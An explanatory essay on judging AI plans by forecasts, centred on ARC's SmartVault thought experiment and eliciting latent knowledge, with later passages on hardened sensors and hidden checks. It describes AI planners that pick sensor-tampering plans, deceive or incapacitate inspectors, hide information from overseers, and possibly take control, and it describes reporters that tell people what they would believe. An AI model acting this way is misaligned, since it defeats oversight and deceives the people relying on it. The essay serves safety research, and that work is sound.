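# Judging AI plans by predicted outcomes when the AI supplies the predictions

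## What does it mean to judge a plan by its predicted outcome?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, moving a robot arm or switching machinery on and off. A plan is the sequence of actions it proposes to take. The overseer is the person or team who decides whether the agent may carry out a plan. The overseer can judge short, familiar plans by reading them. This stops working once an AI system proposes plans that people cannot follow, because the plans are very long or require knowledge that people lack.

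One way to judge AI plans is to have an AI model forecast what each plan will lead to, and let the overseer decide whether she wants that outcome. She then doesn't need to understand how the plan works.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) describes a coding agent that writes and runs a database migration, a script that changes how a database is organised. The script is valid and matches the user's request, but it silently drops a rule that ties one table to another, and other services depend on that rule. An overseer could judge the steps by reading the script before it runs and approving it if every line looks sensible. She could judge the result by letting the script run and seeing what breaks. Or she could judge the forecast by asking a model what state the database and the services will be in afterwards, and deciding on that basis. She may well miss the problem if she only reads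 the script, because the harm happens a step or two after it runs. If she waits for the result, she will find the problem only after the services have gone down.

An overseer can judge the forecast before anything has happened, as she could by reading the script, and doing so takes no more technical understanding than waiting for the result. But it makes her dependent on the model that produced the forecast. If she read the script or waited, she would see the real script or the real services, whereas here she sees only the model's output, and her judgement can be no better than that output.

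The same distinction applies to training an AI system. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, uses the example of an AI business adviser. Developers could train the adviser on eventual business returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate recommendations that a human supervisor, using AI tools, finds good in foresight. Ought also describes a design in between, in which the adviser imitates human choices but uses a black-box predictor of long-term results to pick among options that look about equally good. A system can also rely on the forecast for the whole choice, instead of using it only to break ties.

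### The SmartVault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment about the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. The building has many sensors and actuators (devices that move or switch things), which in the right combination can stop even very sophisticated robbers. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they do not know how to work the actuators well enough to protect the diamond, so they build an AI system to do it.

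The central part of the system is a predictor, a learned model that takes in the camera footage so far and one possible sequence of actions. It outputs a predicted video of what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. This video is the forecast.

People then watch predicted videos and rate them. A computer can consider too many plans for people to watch a video of each, so a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The last part, the planner, searches through many action sequences. It runs each one through the predictor, scores the predicted video with the rating model, and executes the sequence with the highest score. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search, though a practical system would use learned shortcuts. They also assume that the SmartVault chooses all its actions at once, whereas a real one would act, observe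 the result and plan again.

The whole procedure fits in a line. Write *o* for what the camera has shown so far, *a* for a plan, *P*(*o*, *a*) for the predicted video and *R* for the score that the rating model gives a video. The chosen plan is

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} R(P(o, a))$$

that is, of all the plans the planner tries, the one whose forecast gets the highest rating. A realistic predictor would be uncertain, and would assign probabilities to many possible videos *v*. The planner would then maximise the average rating:

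$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \mathbb{E}_{v \sim P(\cdot \mid o, a)}[R(v)]$$

Neither formula contains a term for the diamond. The plan affects the score only through the video.

Suppose a thief is walking towards the vault, and one plan is to shut and lock the door. The predictor generates a video in which the door closes and the diamond stays on its pedestal, and the rating model scores the video highly, as a person would. The overseer hardly needs the forecast, because she can understand the plan herself. If the video showed the diamond vanishing when the door closed, she would doubt the predictor.

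Another plan sends several thousand signals to actuators all over the building, in an order nobody can explain. The predicted video shows the thief gone and the diamond on its pedestal. If this video looks slightly better than the one with the locked door, the planner picks the incomprehensible plan. The signals might trap the thief in some clever way, or they might swap the diamond for a fake or alter what the camera shows (sensor tampering). The overseer cannot tell which from the signals, and if the predicted videos are identical, the rating model must give the plans identical scores.

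The formula also always returns a plan, so if every forecast looks bad, the planner still executes the one that looks least bad. Madapathi's planner instead simulates each candidate action several steps ahead and discards any whose forecast breaks a safety condition. It then chooses the remaining action with the highest predicted value. If none remain, it defers, which in practice would mean handing the decision to a person. An overseer who wants the power to refuse needs something like this, since a pure maximiser ranks the plans but gives her no way to reject them all.

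### Why anyone would want this

The main reason to judge a plan by its predicted outcome is that people can often recognise a good end state without being able to produce it or follow the route there. The SmartVault's owners, for example, cannot operate its actuators, but they know what a safe diamond looks like. An overseer who insists on understanding every step gives up whatever an AI system can do beyond human understanding, which may be most of the system's value.

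Some harm also cannot be undone, so seeing the result is no use to an overseer. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and is asked to set up the programming language Python for a project. To get the code running, the agent changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. Package managers and critical services depend on the old version, and recovery may mean reinstalling the system. A check on the action alone would probably pass the change, because it looks like a harmless upgrade.

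Learning by trial and error makes this worse, because an agent that learns only from experience has to cause an accident to learn to avoid it. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem by building what is in effect a small working SmartVault. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid the edge, and a model trained on these recordings learned to generate video of what the agent would see after any series of movements. A contractor then spent 10 hours watching predicted videos and drawing a curve under each to show how well things were going from moment to moment. A second model learned to reproduce the curves. To act, the agent sampled 128 random sequences of 100 movements, chose the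 one with the best predicted score, carried out its first 50 movements and planned again.

In the arena with the open edge, this method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than a standard trial-and-error algorithm. Human mistakes during the recordings were the main obstacle to getting close to zero. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, so the loop can work, at least in a toy world with a competent predictor. The experiment also revealed a minor problem with ratings, which is that they can favour the wrong behaviour. The contractor's curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best-rated behaviour would have been to walk up to one and stand there, and the researchers had to program in a bonus for eating it.

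Another reason to judge forecasts is that some results arrive too late to learn from. Ought lists long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as tasks where developers have no access to outcomes. With a forecast, the overseer at least has something to judge today. This reason seems weaker than the others, though, because a predictor also learns from outcomes. If a policy's effects take twenty years to appear, developers have little data for training or checking the predictor. Ought uses these tasks to argue for supervising the steps instead. Judging forecasts seems most useful when enough similar cases have played out for a predictor to learn from, but a failure in the current case would be too harmful to risk.

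### Refusing plans that nobody understands

An overseer could avoid judging plans by their predicted outcomes if she rejected every plan she could not understand. Christiano and colleagues consider this option but do not want to rely on it, because they worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences may turn out to be a very effective way to use powerful AI. If it does, there will be strong incentives to build such systems, and somebody may deploy one even at significant risk, so restraint by careful developers would not be stable. ARC would prefer to find a way to train these systems that makes them safe without making them much less capable, so that nobody has an economic reason to use the dangerous version.

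The argument depends on whether incomprehensible plans outperform those people can understand. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that they will, but are preparing for the worst case, in which they do. If plans that people can understand perform nearly as well, people would lose little by refusing the rest, and ordinary caution or regulation might be enough to prevent their use. The strength of the argument also depends on the field, since a modest advantage might tempt no one in medicine but many people in finance or war.

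### Agents that forecast before they act

Simple versions of the loop are now common. Researchers usually call the predictor a world model, meaning a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 400 works on the subject, from robotics to web browsing.

*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for text-based household and science tasks that uses a softened form of the SmartVault's rule. At each step, a language model proposes up to eight actions, and a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each one. A language-model evaluator gives each action a score *C* between 0 and 100, with lower scores for actions that seem likely to bring progress or useful information. The system weights each action in proportion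 to exp(−*C*/10), so an action that scores 10 points lower than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. A final controller receives the predictions and weights and chooses one action, the only one carried out in the environment.

With one of the language models Lu and colleagues tried, the agent solved 65.7% of the household tasks at the first attempt, against 20.1% for a standard agent that commits to a single proposal. Choosing between rival forecasts accounted for about five points of that difference, since the agent still solved 60.4% when they allowed it only one candidate action per step.

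*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, is closer to the SmartVault because its forecasts are pictures. A two-armed robot generates several candidate two-second movements, predicts the camera images that would follow each one, scores the predicted situations and performs the movement with the best score. On two difficult tasks, picking up scattered sweets and putting one into a sliding-seal bag, planning this way raised the robot's average task score by 12.5 points. Planning took about five seconds of computing per movement.

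Neither system has a human overseer. In Lu and colleagues' agent, a language model judges the plans, and they write that real deployment would need human oversight because inaccurate forecasts could lead to unsafe actions. The robot's scores come from a model trained on how earlier attempts ended. Anyone can understand the plans, such as "open the fridge" or two seconds of arm movement. These results show that forecasting before acting already improves performance, which gives some support to ARC's worry about incentives, but they are not evidence that plans beyond human understanding would perform better still.

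### Who makes the forecast

In the SmartVault, the predictor and the planner are separate parts of one system, but other arrangements are possible. *Cosmos Policy* uses a single architecture to propose movements, predict images and score them. In *SafePred*, a separate language model forecasts the short-term and long-term consequences of another agent's action, and sends the action back for revision if the predicted risk is too high. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, distinguishes a simulator, which produces possible futures for an agent to choose among, from a verifier, which screens or rewrites an action the agent has already proposed. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts that an agent may ignore with forecasts that can block its actions. They used both the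 agent's own underlying model and different models as predictors, and found no consistent gain in safety.

The choice of predictor matters partly because a system that forecasts the outcomes of its own plans can repeat its mistakes in the forecasts. The *Cosmos Policy* robot first learned from human demonstrations, nearly all of them successful, so its predictor was trained on few failures. It could forecast a firm grip on the bag's slider when the robot in fact let go. The researchers had to train it further on 648 recorded attempts, including failures, before its forecasts were good enough to plan with. An outside predictor with different training might have caught such an error. But if a plan depends on something that only the planning system has learned, a weaker outside predictor will forecast its outcome badly. For plans that people cannot follow, the predictor probably has to be about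 as capable as the planning system.

If developers reward one model for getting its plans approved and also let it write the forecasts, a flattering forecast earns approval just as a good plan does. The SmartVault prevents this particular problem. Its predictor learns to match what the camera will show, whether or not the overseer will like it. Its planner cannot edit the forecast, so it can affect what the overseer sees only through its choice of plan.

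## How can a plan with a good forecast be a bad plan?

The SmartVault's planner cannot edit forecasts, but it can search for plans whose forecasts look better than their actual results would be. Such a plan may make the sensors show something false, so that the forecast correctly predicts misleading readings. The predictor may also be wrong about the plan, or the plan may change or mislead the people who judge it. A remedy for one of these failures often does not fix another.

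### A correct forecast of a false picture

Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in the room, then carries the diamond away. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a competition to find ways to get a model to report what it knows, describes a series of these robberies. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery, half a second in the second, a quarter of a second in the third, and so on. By the tenth it takes about two milliseconds, short enough to fall between two frames of the video. A person watching would catch the first nine thieves and miss the tenth, although the ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical.

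The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, so there is no error for more training data to correct. A better predictor may even make things worse, because the plan gets a high score only if the predictor is good enough to foresee the trick. A crude predictor that had never learned about screens might forecast an empty pedestal, and the planner would then reject the plan.

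Christiano and colleagues argue that such a predictor must in some sense "know" about the screen, since otherwise it could not forecast what the camera will show once it no longer shows the room. They want to find a way to extract that information from the predictor, but until someone does, the overseer can judge the plan only by the video.

A process *C* turns the true state of the room, *s*, into a video, *v* = *C*(*s*). An honest plan gets a good video by making *s* good. A plan that tampers with the sensor can instead alter *C*, for example by breaking into the software that carries the camera's signal, or change *s* in a way that *C* does not register, for example by swapping the diamond for a glass copy. All three plans get the same rating, *R*(*v*). The thief can also do the tampering himself. If he puts his own screen in front of the camera, a plan for the SmartVault to do nothing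 has an excellent forecast.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already described the problem formally for agents that learn from a numerical reward. In its model, the agent's actions can alter the link between what matters for the task and the data used to compute the reward. In its example, a small grid world of rocks and diamonds, the agent gains more reward by altering that link than by doing its task. The paper treats this as one case of a wider problem, because a badly chosen reward can favour the wrong behaviour even when every sensor works, as the ratings did in the apple-collecting arena.

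### A mistaken forecast

Every predictor makes errors, and a planner that keeps the plans with the best forecasts tends to keep plans whose forecasts are too good. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens with published world models in simulated tasks. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted endings come closest to the goal, draws new sequences that resemble those, and repeats.

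As this search continued, the predicted results kept improving, but the plan solved fewer of the 148 problems: 56% after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The plan after 30 rounds failed on about half of the problems that a plan from some earlier round had solved. In one case the model forecast that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

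Longer search does not always do this much damage. Tian and colleagues tried thirteen combinations of world model, task and planning method. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Some of the failures in the two-room task came from faulty training data, in which the recorded positions did not match the pictures. It seems more worrying that the forecasts gave an overseer almost no way to spot failing plans. The predicted score distinguished them from successful plans barely better than chance, and the predicted endings looked about as realistic as real images.

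The planned actions were more useful. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer which movements would have produced the predicted states, and they penalised plans whose movements differed from these. Success in the two-room task rose from 39% to 76%. This check relies on a mismatch between the plan and its forecast, so it would probably not catch the thief's screen, where the forecast does follow from the plan.

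*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) traces many of these errors to the search, which can try actions unlike any in the training data. These actions lead to states that were rare or absent in training, and small errors then grow as the model predicts further ahead. The paper proposes correcting the sequences that planning produces and training the model on those as well.

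This remedy works because running the plan exposes a mistaken forecast. If the overseer expected to see a diamond and the camera shows an empty pedestal, developers can add the case to the training data. This helps little if the first failure is irreversible. Running the plan doesn't expose sensor tampering, because the camera shows the diamond as predicted. The overseer then has one more reason to trust the predictor, and the case enters the training data as a success.

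### A plan that works on the judge

A plan can also score well by changing the people whose approval counts. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. If developers score the plan by her opinion at that point, it scores very well. The cameras worked and the forecasts were correct, including the forecast of her approval, and she could look back over the five years and find nothing wrong.

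An AI system may find it easier to make people approve of its results than to produce results they would already approve of. For instance, making money in a competitive economy is hard, and a system that has to do so on people's behalf might find it easier to make them delighted with whatever it achieved. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people who don't live in a possible future should evaluate it, so that a plan gains nothing by making the people in that future easy to please. The SmartVault already works a little like this, since the overseer judges a plan today by watching a predicted video of tomorrow.

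But that video can still mislead her. If the planner compares a great many videos, one may get the highest rating because of some quirk in the people who rated the examples, or in the model that imitates them. A human inspector who visits the vault is in effect another sensor. Christiano and colleagues worry most that the SmartVault, probably together with other AI systems, will incapacitate the inspector and write her report itself.

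### Why the search finds the tampering

This can happen even if the planner doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans and all its forecasts are correct. Ten of the plans tamper with the camera while the thief takes the diamond, and the other 9,990 are honest attempts to protect it. The best honest plan has only a 97% forecast chance of ending with a diamond on camera, because thieves are resourceful and doors jam. The tampering plans have a 99.9% chance, because the camera feed shows a recording of the diamond whatever the thief does.

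If a video with a diamond is rated 1 and a video without one is rated 0, a plan's average rating is its forecast chance of showing the diamond. The planner therefore picks a tampering plan every time, even though a plan drawn at random would be honest 99.9% of the time.

The more plans a planner searches, the more likely it is to find one that involves tampering. A planner that looked at 100 of the 10,000 plans, chosen at random, would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one tampering plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 65%, and with 5,000 it is 99.9%. So a weak planner may have a good safety record only because it has searched few plans.

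Now suppose the owners install a second camera and a scale under the pedestal, and these defeat nine of the ten tampering plans.

| Plans | Number | Forecast chance of a good reading, old sensors | Forecast chance of a good reading, new sensors | Chance the diamond is really there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best honest plan | 1 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Other honest plans | 9,989 | at most 97% | at most 97% | same as forecast |
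| Tampering that the new sensors catch | 9 | 99.9% | 5% | about 0% |
| Tampering that they miss | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | about 0% |

The owners could truthfully say that their new sensors stop 90% of known attacks. The planner will still tamper, because the tenth plan now has the best forecast. Write *H* for the set of honest plans, *T* for the set of tampering plans and *p*(*a*) for the forecast chance that plan *a* leads to good readings. The planner chooses an honest plan only if

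$$\max_{a \in H} p(a) > \max_{a \in T} p(a)$$

that is, if the best honest plan beats the best tampering plan. The number of tampering plans does not appear in this condition, so removing most of them achieves nothing unless the owners also remove the best.

If the owners can lower the tenth plan's forecast to 96%, the planner switches to honest protection. But against a more skilful gang, the best honest plan might have only a 60% chance, and with the same sensors the planner would still choose the tenth plan. Sensors that are good enough for easy work may therefore fail on hard work, which is where people most want help from a capable AI.

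The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that tampering is more reliable than doing the task. This will often be false. Locking a door, for example, is easier than forging the output of several independent sensors. If every task were easier to do than to fake, there would be little to worry about.

### The case for better sensors

The natural response is to make tampering harder than the task. Owners can install many cameras that watch one another, so that a plan has to fool all of them at once. Christiano and colleagues agree that setting up many independent sensors is good. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* adds that people can study how each sensor might fail and hire attackers to try to defeat it. It also argues that, in the modern world, it is hard to imagine a human rebellion that succeeded without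 leaving a trace.

The owners can also use a very conservative standard. They only need to judge whether tampering might have produced the recorded actions and observations, which does not require a sensor that reliably detects tampering. They can refuse a plan if anything in the record is avoidably strange. In the example above, they could wrongly refuse half of the honest plans and still have almost 5,000 left. The drawback is that some of the best plans may also be among the strangest.

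Other AI systems can help people design the sensors and find their weaknesses. People could then use all the other AI available to them to check an AI that plans with a predictor nobody understands, which is a much better position than they would be in alone. This assumes that developers can train helpers they trust. The Alignment Research Center thinks there are many promising options here that nobody has explored thoroughly.

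Many frightening plans also involve building another agent to do the tampering. People can watch for this delegation, which may be easier to recognise than the tampering itself.

A weaker aim is to make sensors robust enough that no one could tamper with them by accident. If randomly generated plans almost never fool the sensors, tampering becomes a problem only when some process favours plans that tamper, and developers might be able to detect that process. They would still have to show that whatever proposes the plans can tell deliberate tampering from an honest attempt, which the Alignment Research Center expects to be the harder step.

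### Hidden sensors and later tests

Owners could also keep a sensor secret, such as a seismograph under the floor. They would leave its readings out of the predictor's training and the score, and use them only to check whether the system works. Fooling the seismograph would not improve a plan's score, and if a plan fooled only the camera, the two sensors' records would not match.

Some tampering will fool even a hidden sensor. A good fake diamond looks real on every camera in the building, including those the planner doesn't know about, so a hidden sensor is most useful if it measures something quite different from the others. It also becomes less reliable with use. If it exposes a tampering system and the developers retrain the system until the alarms stop, the retraining may have made the system honest, or it may have selected for tampering that the sensor can't detect.

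The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines a more ambitious version. People who can see the hidden readings judge what happened in each training example, and developers use these judgements to train a model to answer questions about the room. The model might work out which extra sensors exist, either by noticing them or by learning where their owners have tended to put them in the past. It could then predict all the readings and give whatever answer a person would reach from the full set, even when that answer is wrong.

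Another proposal is to train the predictor on descriptions of sensors. Developers would install randomly chosen sensors, train the predictor to forecast each sensor's reading from its description, and then have it forecast the readings of thousands of imaginary sensors. But every description in training would belong to a real sensor, so a predictor that models the world well may treat the description of a nonexistent one as a sign that something odd has happened to the data. Its output might then mean very little. Even a sensible forecast could be useless if an AI system corrupts every sensor it finds. It would have corrupted the imaginary sensor too, so the correct forecast is the corrupted reading.

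The owners could instead investigate afterwards, perhaps by asking another AI to design a test, such as an X-ray that would show that the room is empty. This fails if the plan has also corrupted the instruments that record the test. In an extreme case, tiny machines replace the objects in the room with copies and fake the result of every experiment, so that someone who cracks an egg hears the right sound and sees a yolk. Even with tampering this thorough, the AI could still get the information it needs by hiding it in fine details of a video that looks innocent to people.

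Tests can also produce false alarms, since an AI asked to propose a test for tampering might propose one that does the tampering itself. Developers might try to detect this by counting the steps in the test, since revealing old tampering should take fewer steps than creating new tampering. The Alignment Research Center gives a case where this fails. Suppose that tampering that took 10*N* + 100 steps can be exposed by undoing it in *N* steps. A simple attempt of 200 steps then takes only 10 to expose. But tampering of 3,100 steps takes 300 to expose, which is more than the 200 needed to tamper with an untouched room, so the heavily tampered room looks safer than the untouched one.

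These are arguments that each method could fail, without estimates of how likely failure is. Several depend on the AI being able to secretly build things far beyond present technology. A hidden seismograph and a surprise inspection might catch a great deal if the AI can only block a camera or edit a file.

### What repeated hardening leaves behind

Christiano and colleagues still do not want to rely on sensors, because the approach may fail once AI systems can carry out sufficiently complex plans, and ARC is looking for methods that work in the worst case. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

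The Alignment Research Center later raised the worry that, for a trained predictor, a sensor reading may be whatever number finally ends up in a dataset in some data centre. AI systems that seized the data centre could then erase everything the sensors had recorded, however good the sensors were. It is also frightening to live in a world where the most capable systems would in effect tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power stops them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock might be enough to tip that balance.

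Even so, ARC concedes that people may be able to overcome these difficulties for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems. This seems the strongest point in favour of sensors, since much of the useful work on better methods could happen during that time.

The same work also warns that if people keep improving their measurements, they may get AI systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly and catastrophically disempower humanity. The example with 10,000 plans shows how this could happen. Early on, the planner picks crude tampering, someone notices, and the owners add a sensor. After enough rounds, the best remaining tampering plan scores below the best honest one, and the planner protects the diamond. The good results that follow for years are real, but the planner is still choosing by the readings. If a later version searches ten million plans instead of ten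 thousand, or if the task gets harder, a tampering plan may score highest again.

Because the owners have already removed every kind of bad plan they could detect, a bad plan that still gets a good forecast has to fool the cameras, the scale, the seismograph and the inspector together. The surest way to do that may be to take control of all of them, along with anyone who might object. The owners have therefore replaced small, visible failures with the possibility of a large, invisible one. A good record beforehand would tell them little, since they would see the same record whether the danger was gone or the current planner was just not capable enough to find such a plan.

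This is an argument against treating hardened sensors as a permanent solution, but it does not show that owners would be safer with worse ones. It suggests that owners should count how often they have had to patch the system and become more suspicious as the number grows.

### From diamonds to people

The diamond stands in for things that matter more. Suppose that people hand over a great deal of work to powerful AI systems, and the forecasts show humans who look safe and lead the lives they want. Christiano and colleagues list ways in which this picture could be false:

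- The data may not come from the camera at all.
- The light detectors inside the camera may have failed.
- The camera may work but point at a moving picture of a human.
- The figures in front of it may be machines built to look like humans.
- They may be real humans, but actors trained to seem happy.
- They may be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

The list moves inward from the cable to the brain, and better cameras help with only the first few entries. In every case, the scene looks normal because someone worked to make it look normal. A moving picture could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their business only if someone made sure it did. Ordinarily, a person looks the same as she did yesterday because people do not change much in a day.

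Christiano and colleagues therefore want to know why the picture looks as it does. In their example, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he answers "Paris." Normally he says so because he learned it at school and is inclined to answer honestly. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that produces the same word, the conversation sounds identical, but it would be false to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it at school.

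They do not ask for every hidden influence to be revealed. They would accept "randomness" as an explanation if tiny machines nudged Bob towards "7" when Alice asked for a random number, because people have no better account of such choices. Such an influence could still matter if someone used it to shift what Bob wants over many years, as the paperclip advertisement did.

People are also harder to check than diamonds. An owner who doubts that the diamond is real can weigh it or scratch glass with it. The obvious way to check whether a person is well is to ask her, but a plan that changes her also changes her answer.

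## Can an AI be trained to say when its forecast is misleading?

If the predictor represents the thief's screen internally, the overseer could ask it "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" before approving a plan, and reject the plan if the answer was no. She would not need to understand why the camera would still show the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting such answers eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The knowledge is latent because the model uses it to make the forecast, but the forecast does not show it.

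ARC limits the problem to questions with a plain answer. In the discussion of its report, it describes a robber who steals the diamond with technology that nobody could explain to the owners. The owners would still understand the statement that the diamond is gone. ARC asks only for plain factual answers like this one, and thinks they may be enough to judge plans by.

The predictor works in two stages, first working out what is happening in the room and then turning the result into a video. Christiano and colleagues suggest attaching a second output, called the reporter, to the first stage. The reporter takes the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language and produces an answer.

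Developers can train the reporter only on questions that they can answer themselves. They might let a weak AI run the SmartVault, so that people can follow everything that happens from the video and the actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only crudely. People label each case, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The developers hope that it will then also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that representation into words.

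### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain fact and arrows run from each fact to those that depend on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. Given the values of a few nodes, one can calculate the probabilities for all the others.

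A small example has four nodes in each net. In the predictor's net, the plan affects whether the diamond is on its pedestal and whether there is a screen in front of the camera, and these two together determine the video. The screen node has three values: no screen, a slow screen that people can see going up, and a fast screen that goes up between two frames. The person's net is the same, except that her screen node lacks the fast value because she has never thought of a screen that fast. In her net, a video of an undisturbed diamond can only mean that the diamond is there.

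One possible reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, reads the answer off the predictor's diamond node. Another, the human simulator, takes only the plan and the predicted video from the predictor, computes what the person's net would infer from them, and gives that as its answer.

| Case | Diamond really there? | Video | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
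|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door stops the thief | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes the diamond | No | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a slow screen | No | Screen rises, then diamond | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a fast screen (not in training) | No | Diamond | None | No | Yes |

Training tries to make the reporter's loss small. A simple loss is the share of the *N* training cases in which the reporter's answer *r*(*x*) differs from the person's label *y*:

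$$L(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

Both reporters have a loss of exactly zero on the first three cases, so the loss does not favor either. More cases of the same kind would not help, because the two reporters disagree only where people cannot tell what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post for general readers, likens the choice between them to a coin flip. If training produces the human simulator, the overseer is no better off than she was without a reporter, because the reporter will also give a reassuring answer about a plan that would fool her.

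In the example, direct translation looks easy because the predictor has a node for the diamond. A real predictor might instead have a node for every point in the room, with a value for what is at that point. The direct translator would then have to search all the points for a diamond and translate its location into "on the pedestal" or "in the robber's bag". The less the predictor's concepts resemble human ones, the more work translation takes.

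### Wrong labels

The direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss when the training data is labelled correctly, but mistakes by the people who label it give the human simulator a lower loss. Suppose there are 10,000 training cases, and in 20 of them a fast screen has fooled the person labelling them. The direct translator gives the true answer in those 20 cases, so its loss is 0.2%. The human simulator repeats her mistakes, so its loss is zero. Random slips do less harm, because the human simulator models how she reasons and does not predict them.

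Learning to answer correctly need not be harder than learning to predict what people believe. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that "predict what humans think" is a short instruction, but a model that follows it still has to learn to reason as humans do. However, if the labels reflect human biases, the model can do better by copying those biases.

Christiano and colleagues expect that developers can deal with most of this. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and a second AI could point out how that person might be wrong. They could also look for the few cases that influence the reporter unusually strongly, and relabel those more carefully. If 10,000 examples are enough for training, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. But perfect labels only restore the tie, and most of ARC's work on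 the problem is about how to make training favour the honest reporter.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC studies the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which this training would produce a bad reporter, and the builder may argue that the world is impossible or that the training would work there. If neither argument succeeds, the builder has to propose a new method.

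The breaker's world may be unlikely, but it has to be consistent, and the failure in it has to be clear. The model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and in some sense have the information to answer correctly, for example because it correctly predicts the effects of an event while reporting that the event did not happen. Christiano and colleagues use this harsh standard because they fear that methods that work for AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning. The standard also saves time, because they can reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to test one. However, a proposal that fails it may still work in most of the worlds developers are likely to face.

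### Trying to get better data

The simplest way to break the tie would be to find training cases that fool an observer but where the developers can learn the truth another way.

A trusted person could operate the SmartVault herself and try to fool observers. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't, so she supplies the label. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

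The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. Later, the SmartVault finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. Checks based on human knowledge can't reveal the attack, so the reporter outputs that the diamond is safe.

The builder could respond by using AI assistants to extend human knowledge. The assistants would run experiments and explain their discoveries, and the operator would use what she learned to stage more sophisticated tampering. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants are honest and do this as well as possible. They object that a model trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to reduce its loss, may acquire some kinds of knowledge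 with far fewer resources than anyone would need to acquire them in a form that people understand. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that needs few resources beyond those used to train the unsafe system, which limits what the assistants can use. If the predictor has learned something that the assistants cannot explain within that limit, a reporter that simulates the best-informed human will still miss some tampering.

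This objection depends on the assumption that explanations are hard to produce. If they turn out to be easy to produce, people could keep up with the predictor through ordinary research and would have much less need to question it.

The builder can also try to skip the research. In imitative generalization, a search procedure picks the change to the person's model of the world that lets her predict best. She then uses the changed model to operate the vault and label the results. This could give her the predictor's knowledge with about as much computation as the predictor uses. But the model that predicts best may contain nothing that she recognises as a diamond or a robber. She could then forecast the video very well without being able to tell what was in the room.

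Christiano and colleagues compare her position to that of people who receive the source code of a simulation of their own universe. They might learn to read the code far faster than they could have written it, and the right match between its variables and everyday things might be obvious once they found it. But nobody has described how to recognise that match in general, and finding it is the same task as finding the direct translator.

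### Penalties and the ELK prize

In its contest rules, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the organisation suspects that better data cannot solve the problem alone, and that training has to depend on the structure of the reporter as well as on its answers. Developers could do this by adding a penalty Ω(*r*) to the loss, with a number λ that sets its weight:

$$L(r) + \lambda\,\Omega(r)$$

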